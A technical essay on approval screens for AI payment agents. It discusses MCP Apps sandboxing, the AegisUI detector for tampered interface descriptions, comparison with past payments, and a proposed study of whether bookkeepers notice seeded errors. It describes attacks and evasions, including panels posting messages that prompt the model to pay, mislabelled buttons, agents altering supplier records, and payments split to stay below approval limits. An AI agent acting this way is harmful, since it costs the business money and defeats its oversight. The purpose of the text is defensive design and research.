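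When an agent pays by operating the bank's website, the action that needs approval is a click, which has no named fields for payee or amount. The host application could show a picture of the page but could not guarantee what the click would do. A direct connection to the bank's payment system avoids this problem because the payment arrives as a list of values. The company can then label every payment as irreversible and leave the language model to judge less serious actions.

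### Isolating generated and third-party panels

A payment screen may share a window with panels from other companies. In November 2025, the project behind Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, announced MCP Apps, an extension for such panels (Model Context Protocol, 2025). It lets a tool's provider put charts, forms and other interactive content inside a chat.

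The specification, *SEP-1865* by Salomon, Yosef and colleagues (2025), became stable in January 2026. It requires the host application to run every panel in a sandbox, an isolated frame with restricted permissions. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* states that a panel cannot access the host application's page, cookies or storage, so it cannot redraw an approval screen that the host application displays outside the frame.

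The specification is much less strict about asking the user.

| Measure | Host application's duty |
|---|---|
| Run each panel in a sandbox | Required |
| Block connections to web addresses the provider has not declared | Required |
| Reject a panel's request to use a tool reserved for the model | Required |
| Show clearly where a panel begins and ends | Recommended |
| Ask the user before carrying out an action a panel requests | Optional |

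By default, a panel can use the same tools from its provider as the agent can. A button on an invoice panel could therefore start a payment without further confirmation, unless the host application asks for it. Even if the provider reserves the payment tool for the model, a panel can post a message to the chat in the user's name, such as "pay this invoice now", which could lead the model to make the payment. The host application may ask for consent before adding the message, but it does not have to.

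It is therefore safest for the host application to require approval just before any payment, because the check then applies whether a person, a panel or the agent started the process.

Isolation also does not control what a panel displays. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that a panel can still show misleading content, so they advise host applications to mark its boundaries. Other parts of the specification make those boundaries less obvious by letting a host application pass its colours and fonts to a panel so that the two match, and by letting a panel request to appear without a border or fill the whole window. The host application can refuse these requests, and a payment program should refuse them while an approval is waiting.

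Host applications can also inspect a panel's template before using it and keep a list of approved versions. This works best for panels that stay the same. If a model wrote a new panel for each request, every panel would be an unapproved version, and a person or program would have to inspect it before the bookkeeper could see it.

### Finding misleading descriptions automatically

A structured screen description, such as A2UI uses, can pass format checks even if a button's label doesn't match its action. Uddin and Hajira (2026), in *AegisUI*, give the example of a "View invoice" button that deletes an account. A payment form with an added password field can also pass, as can a chart of company averages that takes its data from individual salaries.

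Uddin and Hajira built a detector that examines a description before the host application draws it. They had no real attacks to learn from, so they wrote a program to generate 4,000 artificial descriptions for booking, shopping, data analysis, forms and workflow approval. They tampered with 1,000 of these, using five kinds of attack. The attacks added fields that ask for passwords or card details, connected displays to private data, buried the screen in extra layers, gave dangerous buttons harmless labels, or changed the order of steps so that approval came before checking.

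The researchers reduced each description to 18 numbers, such as how many parts it had, how deeply they were nested and how often words like "password" appeared. One number was the share of parts that had a harmless label but a risky action. They used 3,200 descriptions to train three detectors and the remaining 800 to test them. Random Forest learned from descriptions marked as normal or tampered. The autoencoder learned only from normal ones and flagged anything that didn't fit their pattern. Isolation Forest looked for outliers among unmarked descriptions.

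| Detector | Tampered descriptions caught (hit rate) | Normal descriptions flagged (false-alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Random Forest | 148 of 200 (74%) | 3 of 600 (0.5%) |
| Autoencoder | 147 of 200 (74%) | 39 of 600 (6.5%) |
| Isolation Forest | 87 of 200 (44%) | 28 of 600 (5%) |

Random Forest caught every screen with excessive layers and did well on added password fields. It did worst on mislabelled buttons, the attack most like a "Save draft" button that sends the payment. This is partly because a single wrong button barely raises the mismatch score. In a 20-part description, for example, the score is only 1/20, or 0.05, and the other 19 parts look normal. Uddin and Hajira suggest examining each part separately.

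In real use, far fewer than a quarter of screens would be attacks, so a larger share of the alarms would be false. Suppose someone had tampered with 100 of every 100,000 screens. At the rates in the test, Random Forest would catch 74 of them and raise about 500 false alarms, so 13% of its alarms would be genuine. Only about 1% of the autoencoder's alarms would be genuine.

The real rates could be worse, because the researchers invented both the normal screens and the attacks, and they did not test attackers who knew how the detector worked. The detector also has no information about what the bookkeeper owes, so it could miss a transfer with one wrong digit but a normal label, action and layout.

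The approval screen deals with the mislabelled payment button more simply than a detector does. Whatever the button's label, the host application displays the payment the button would start and waits for approval. A detector is more useful for actions that don't trigger an approval, such as sending a form, where it could prompt the host application to ask for one.

### Comparing the invoice with the last payment

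Even when an approval screen is accurate, the bookkeeper still has to recognise a wrong account number, such as one where the agent swapped two digits when reading June's invoice. The host application can help by showing values from an earlier payment next to the new ones.

| Approval screen | This payment | Last confirmed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Northgate Packaging | Northgate Packaging |
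| Account number | 4471 9026 | 4471 2096 |
| Amount | €4,180 | €4,050 |
| Due date | 30 June | 31 May |

A person could easily read the two account numbers as the same, but a program that compares every digit would detect the difference and display the panel reserved for changed accounts. The bookkeeper would then call the supplier before approving. The phone number should come from the company's own records, since a forged invoice may include the forger's number. The amount also differs, but amounts normally do, so the host application can show both amounts without a warning.

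Some evidence supports putting past values on the screen. Dhamija describes a student project that built the history of a user's form submissions into the page. Twenty-two people, either with or without the history, processed ten emails about credit cards, three of which were phishing attacks. Dhamija concluded from this work that people pay attention to indicators placed where they are already looking. The study was small and did not involve agents, but it supports showing the old account number beside the new one rather than on a separate history page.

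The comparison works only if the agent can't edit the supplier records. Otherwise it could save the wrong number first and then propose a payment that matched. The host application should therefore require approval for changes to a supplier's details.

Approved mistakes can also corrupt the record. If the bookkeeper approves the wrong account in June, a screen that simply compares each payment with the previous one would show "same account as last payment" in July. A payment should therefore count as confirmed only after the supplier acknowledges receiving the money. Until then, the screen should keep comparing new payments with the May payment.

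Some errors would still pass a check against the records. A new supplier has no earlier payment to compare against. If the agent chooses the wrong supplier from the list, that supplier's name and account number will match, and the bookkeeper will have to notice that the name is wrong.

The benefit could still be large. If ten of the 20 wrong payments in every 1,000 have a wrong account number for a known supplier, the comparison would flag all ten. In the Harvard bank experiment, 14 of the 22 customers using their own accounts stopped at or before the full-page warning. If the bookkeeper stopped as often, they would catch about six of the ten. The other ten wrong payments, such as those with a duplicate invoice or a wrong amount, would need different checks.

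### Errors the approval screen lets through

A payment can be a mistake even when every value on the screen is correct. The bookkeeper may have told the agent not to pay until a damaged delivery was replaced, and the agent may have omitted that condition. The supplier, account, amount and due date would still match the invoice. The host application can't determine what the bookkeeper wanted, but it could show the original instruction word for word beside the payment. A summary by the model would be less useful because it might omit the same condition.

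The host application also can't make anyone read the values before pressing the button. A reliable screen could even discourage people from reading them, if they assume the program has already checked everything on it.

Harm can also build up from actions that are each too small to need approval. If a company requires approval only for payments above €500, an agent could pay a false invoice for €4,800 in ten instalments of €480, and the bookkeeper would never see a request. The host application can prevent this by adding up payments to the same account and requesting approval when the total passes the limit.

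Combinations of different actions are harder to catch. An agent might archive a supplier's warning, mark a dispute as settled and move an invoice to the next payment run. Each step is reversible, so a rule that checks one action at a time would allow them all. The disputed invoice would then look like any other on the approval screen. A link from each payment to the agent's recent changes could help the bookkeeper find the problem, but only if they opened it.

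## Testing whether people still notice errors

Even a fixed approval screen leaves some errors for the bookkeeper to notice unaided, so the missing comparison of stable and generated screens is still worth making. The closest published model is *Vibe Interventions* (Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues, 2026). It gave 300 people either one of four kinds of generated app or a fixed app with similar functions, to help them walk more, eat better or spend less time on screens. It measured motivation and satisfaction after a single session and planted no errors. An experiment on noticing errors would need about as many people, but for two weeks instead of half an hour.

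### Three groups over two weeks

Participants should be people who handle invoices at work. Each would process 20 payments a day to the same dozen suppliers for ten working days. The agent would prepare the payments in advance so that everyone sees the same ones in the same order. Participants could open the original invoice for any payment.

| Group | What stays the same | What changes with each payment |
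|---|---|---|
| Stable | The whole screen | Only the values |
| Generated | The facts shown | Layout, wording and components |
| Generated with fixed key fields | The place and look of the payee, amount, account number, due date and "saved payee" line | Everything else |

The stable screens should be as good as the generated ones. The simplest way to arrange this is to give each person in the stable group one randomly chosen generated screen for the full two weeks. The stable and generated groups then differ only in whether the screen repeats. A company deciding whether to replace a screen its designers have refined for years would need a fourth group using that screen.

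A program should check that every screen shows the same facts, including the "saved payee" line on every correct payment, so that the groups differ only in how the information looks. But this check also removes one way generated screens might do harm, because people would never learn that the line can be missing for no reason. If the experiment finds no loss in people's ability to notice errors, a second one should let the model decide when to show the line.

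Participants also need other work to do, such as answering suppliers' emails. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored it for malfunctions. After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at noticing the system's failures if its reliability stayed constant than if it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they noticed failures well in both cases.

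### Seeding the errors

Seeded errors are errors that researchers insert to see whether people notice them. The first seven days would have none. On the eighth or ninth day, one payment would have a wrong account number, and the "saved payee" line would be missing. On the tenth day, another payment would be for three times the usual amount.

A familiar layout should help people notice the missing line more than the wrong amount, because they can check the amount against what they know about the supplier. If the group using generated screens misses both errors more often, those screens may simply be harder to read.

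The main comparison uses only the wrong account number, so it depends on one error per person. Studies of automation have done the same. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested whether people would detect a single failure over three sessions. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), people watched for one failure in a 30-minute session, and more of them caught it when it occurred in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. The timing of the error should therefore vary in the same way in every group.

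A program, not the agent, should insert the errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which describes a test of how well people work with AI, reports that a model refused all five times when told to state a falsehood about the test materials. Sometimes it explained why, which revealed the error. In the payment experiment, the program would change the account number after the agent prepares the payment and before the model generates the screen. The model should not see the original invoice, or it might point out the discrepancy on some screens but not others.

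How often people notice an error also depends on the particular error. In *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), the share of people who fell for a phishing email ranged from 30% to 88% across four emails. The payment experiment should therefore use several wrong account numbers from different suppliers, and each group should see the same mix.

### Separating noticing from suspicion

A participant scores a hit by rejecting, correcting or querying the incorrect payment before it goes through. Doing the same to a correct payment is a false alarm. Opening the original invoice counts as neither, but the software should record it, because a participant may check a payment and still not act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise treats monitoring and intervention as separate parts of human oversight.

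The number of errors people catch can be misleading on its own, because someone who flags everything will catch every error. In *Gone phishin'* (2016), Casey Canfield and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University showed people 38 emails, half of them phishing. Some identified most of the phishing emails, but only because they suspected nearly every email.

Signal detection theory deals with this by calculating two numbers from the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (F):

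d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z, the inverse of the normal distribution, converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(10%) is about −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well people tell wrong payments from correct ones, and is zero if they query the same share of each. The criterion, c, measures how reluctant they are to query any payment. A higher c means they query fewer payments, both wrong and correct.

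The table gives three invented results.

| Group | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable screen | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Generated screens, result A | 60% | 25% | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| Generated screens, result B | 40% | 3.7% | 1.53 | 1.02 |

In result A, people catch as many errors on the generated screen as on the stable one. They have become worse at telling wrong payments from correct ones, but they make up for it by querying more of both, so the hit rate alone would not show the loss. In 1,000 payments, 20 of them wrong, they would catch 12 errors on either screen, but they would query 245 correct payments on the generated screen, compared with 98 on the stable one.

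In result B, the hit rate falls by a third because people have become less willing to object, although they can tell the payments apart as well as before. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the related point that two AI advice systems can produce equally good decisions overall while leading people to set different thresholds.

Whether a high threshold is a problem depends on what mistakes cost. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* includes a formula for the best threshold. If the benefits of correct decisions are left out, it becomes:

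best threshold = (share correct / share wrong) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Suppose that 2% of payments are wrong, a needless phone call costs €10 and a missed error costs €4,000. The result is (0.98 / 0.02) × (10 / 4,000) ≈ 0.12, so the bookkeeper should query a payment even if its appearance is about eight times as likely for a correct payment as for a wrong one. With these costs, staying silent out of caution, as in result B, would be expensive.

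With one main error per person, researchers have to calculate d′ for each group rather than each participant. A participant's hit rate is either 0% or 100%, and z is infinite at both. A common correction adds half a hit and one trial, but a single catch then becomes 1.5 out of 2, or 75%, which reflects the correction more than the person. The false-alarm rate is easier to measure because each participant sees nearly 200 correct payments. It should come from the last three days, when the errors appear.

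### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose the researchers want to tell a 60% hit rate from a 40% one. They use the usual 5% two-sided test for statistical significance and want 80% power, meaning that if the difference is real, the experiment will detect it 80% of the time. The number of people per group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94.1

The study needs 95 people per group, or 285 in all. If one in ten drops out over the two weeks, the researchers need to recruit about 320. Detecting smaller differences would take many more people.

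| Hit rates to tell apart | People per group |
|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 95 |
| 60% and 50% | 385 |
| 8.6% and 4.3% | About 510 |

The last row uses the share of deceptions detected by people who saw only an opening notice in the study of corrupted agents. If bookkeepers notice so few errors, an experiment with 95 people per group would probably be too small to detect even a halving of the rate. A pilot with 20 or 30 people using the stable screen would give a rough estimate of the rate.

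Groups of 95 should also be large enough to detect the fall in d′ from 1.53 to 0.93, unless people differ very widely in how often they raise false alarms.

### Results that would support or refute the worry

The researchers should publish their main comparison and the smallest drop in error detection they care about before collecting data. The results would then be fairly easy to interpret.

| Result | Meaning |
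|---|---|
| d′ is lower with generated screens, but not when key fields are fixed | Supports the worry and suggests a remedy |
| d′ is lower in both generated groups | Supports the worry, and fixed fields aren't enough |
| Any loss of d′ with generated screens is smaller than the agreed limit | Refutes the worry for this task |
| d′ is higher with generated screens | Refutes the worry, perhaps because variation keeps people reading |
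| d′ is the same, but c is higher and hits are fewer with generated screens | People can still tell errors apart but object less often, so a rule about when to query payments might help |
| Every group misses nearly everything | No evidence about layout, because the error was too hard to see |

A difference that is not statistically significant doesn't rule out that generated interfaces make errors harder to notice. If 60% of people caught the error in each of two groups of 95, the true difference could still be as large as about 14 percentage points in either direction. The experiment would need about 300 people per group to have 80% power to rule out a loss of more than ten points, using a one-sided 5% test. Ahmed and colleagues found no significant difference between the generated apps and the fixed one on their main measures. They reported the smallest effects they had a good chance of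 detecting and did not treat the result as evidence that the apps were equally good.

### What could mislead the researchers

Six problems could produce a difference that has nothing to do with familiarity, or hide one that does.

| Problem | Sign in the data | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Checking times and false alarms on generated screens are still falling when the seeded error appears | Wait until both level off |
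| Unequal screen quality | The groups already differ on the first day, before anyone has learned a layout | Draw all screens from the same pool and replace faulty ones |
| Warning people about errors | Every group raises many false alarms from the start, and people say afterwards that they were looking for mistakes | Describe the study as a test of payment software and explain the errors at the end |
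| Role play | People approve payments within a second or two and rate the task as unrealistic | Recruit people who do this work and tie their pay to handling payments correctly |
| Errors that are too frequent | Hits and false alarms both rise after the first error | Use one main error per person and analyse later ones separately |
| A test that is too short | By the last day, the stable group still finds the account number no faster than the generated group | Add more days |

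Differences in waiting time can also skew a comparison between screens. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, the median session lasted 8.4 minutes with the fixed app and between 19.8 and 32.4 minutes with the generated ones. Planning and writing an app usually took about four minutes, and participants in two of the groups could also request revisions. Pay rose with session length, from $8 to $14. People who wait longer and earn more may judge an app differently, so the payment experiment should use screens prepared in advance.

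Researchers can keep broken screens out of a comparison, but they should report how many they removed. Ahmed and colleagues checked every app before showing it and sent 21 of the 240 first versions back for repair. *When Interfaces Speak* compared generated screens with text on only the 100 tasks whose screens worked in all three sessions. Keeping broken screens out makes a comparison fairer, but it also makes generated screens look more reliable than they would be in daily use.

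Many existing tests contain far too many errors to resemble a bookkeeper's work. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), one, three or five of every ten AI outputs were wrong. A third of the programs in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues had a silent defect. In the phishing test in *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, half the emails were phishing and participants knew the test's purpose. The paper acknowledges that the test may have made people unusually suspicious.

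Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for targets such as weapons in bags or tumours on scans. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations in the response criterion, c. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not reliably change. Smaller studies found bigger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average, but the direction was consistent.

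The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, they mostly learn that there was nothing to find. The payment experiment should therefore leave out this feedback, which bookkeepers rarely get anyway.

Adding extra errors to collect more data would change how well people notice errors. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a T among Ls when only one display in ten contained a T. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, each followed by feedback, helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. Later experiments suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common and was mostly limited to targets that resembled the added ones.

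Even without a hint from the researchers, participants may not treat test payments as real money. In the Harvard bank study, people playing a role were less careful than people using their own accounts. As a partial check, *Eyes on the Phish(er)* asked participants how familiar the email program was, how realistic the scenario seemed and whether they had handled the messages as they would their own. High ratings would be reassuring, but people can find a task realistic and still take less care than they would at work.

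The experiment should keep participants who don't pay attention, since people who approve payments without reading them are part of what it measures. *Careless Participants Are Essential for Our Phishing Study* (2021), based on 600 people from two recruitment services, found that screening for attention also skews the demographics of the sample. In *Better Beware*, Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2019) kept the 32 people who failed their attention checks and included attentiveness in the analysis.

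One of those checks was an email telling people to answer that it was not phishing. Many found the email suspicious and failed the check, so the researchers dropped it. An odd message among the payments could likewise make bookkeepers more wary.

The length of the study matters because expectations take time to form. *You Cannot Optimize What You Cannot Measure* (2026) argues that single sessions miss habituation and how people adjust their trust after errors, and that an interface that works well at minute ten may put people off by the third day. Two weeks is much longer than most studies last, but still short compared with a year of monthly invoices. The 140 payments before the first possible error would at least exceed the 40 repetitions that people needed in the memory experiment on repeated displays.

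Even a well-run experiment may not predict well what happens at work. *Replication* (Canfield, Davis and colleagues, 2017) gave a phishing test to people who had agreed to let researchers monitor their home computers. Test scores had no detectable relationship with whether the computers had malicious software or had visited malicious sites. The 2019 analysis found fewer malicious files among people whose confidence better distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. The monitored group had only 98 people, so neither result is conclusive, but a company should also collect evidence from its own product.

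### Cheaper checks for a product team

Most product teams can't run a two-week experiment before each release, but they can replay known errors without recruiting anyone. A team might collect 20 past errors, such as ones involving a changed account number or a bank warning, and have the model generate 50 screens for each. A program would then check every screen for the evidence a user would need to notice the error. For example, it would check whether the old and new account numbers are both visible without scrolling, whether the warning appears, and whether "Save draft" only saves the draft.

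The program needs more than screenshots. Peng and colleagues conclude that screenshots reveal layout problems, click records reveal broken controls, and system logs reveal mismatches between the screen and outside data. *When Interfaces Speak* similarly recommends comparing what the user submitted with the resulting change in the database.

If none of the 1,000 screens lacks the evidence, the true failure rate for that mix of errors is probably below 0.3% (3 / 1,000, a common rule of thumb). With only 50 screens for a single error, the upper limit is about 6%, so serious errors need more versions. The team should also repeat the test after any change to the model or its instructions. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, the model left a particular fault in its work nine times in ten on one task, but only four times in ten after six facts were added to the materials, even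 though those facts had no bearing on what the person had to do.

Replaying errors tests whether the evidence is on the screen, but not whether people see it. To estimate roughly whether they do, a designer can show 20 people a different generated screen every few seconds and ask each time for the account number or whether the bank gave a warning. If people can't find this information when they know what to look for, they are unlikely to notice it unprompted.

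Once the product is in use, the host application can record every correction, rejection and query. These records include only the errors people caught, so a fall in corrections could mean that the agent has improved or that the bookkeeper has stopped reading. To find the errors people missed, someone has to compare a random sample of approved payments with the original invoices.

Suppose bookkeepers correct 12 wrong payments in three months, and an audit of a tenth of the approved payments finds two more. The approved payments then probably contain about 20 errors in total, so the catch rate is about 12 out of 32, or 38%. Dividing 12 by 14 would give 86%, which is too high because the audit covered only a tenth of the approved payments. With only two errors in the audit, the estimate is very rough, but the team can improve it by combining several quarters.

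A larger company could randomly assign half its bookkeepers to use generated screens and run the same audit on both groups. If 2% of payments are wrong, each group needs about 4,750 payments to produce 95 errors, the number required to distinguish 60% of errors caught from 40%. The company would need more payments if a few bookkeepers handled most of them, because one person's catches and misses tend to resemble each other.

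Companies can also plant errors in real work, as airports do. According to Becker and colleagues, many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of guns or explosives to X-ray images of passengers' bags. Screeners learn immediately when they have spotted a fake, and in the United States those whose monthly results fall below a set standard need more training. A payment program could insert wrong account numbers in the same way, provided the host application blocked the payment even if the bookkeeper approved it.

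Seeded errors may keep staff alert, though the evidence is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. If staff do catch more errors because they expect them, the results will overstate how many they would catch without the programme. A company that seeds only wrong account numbers will also learn little about whether its bookkeepers would notice a duplicate invoice.
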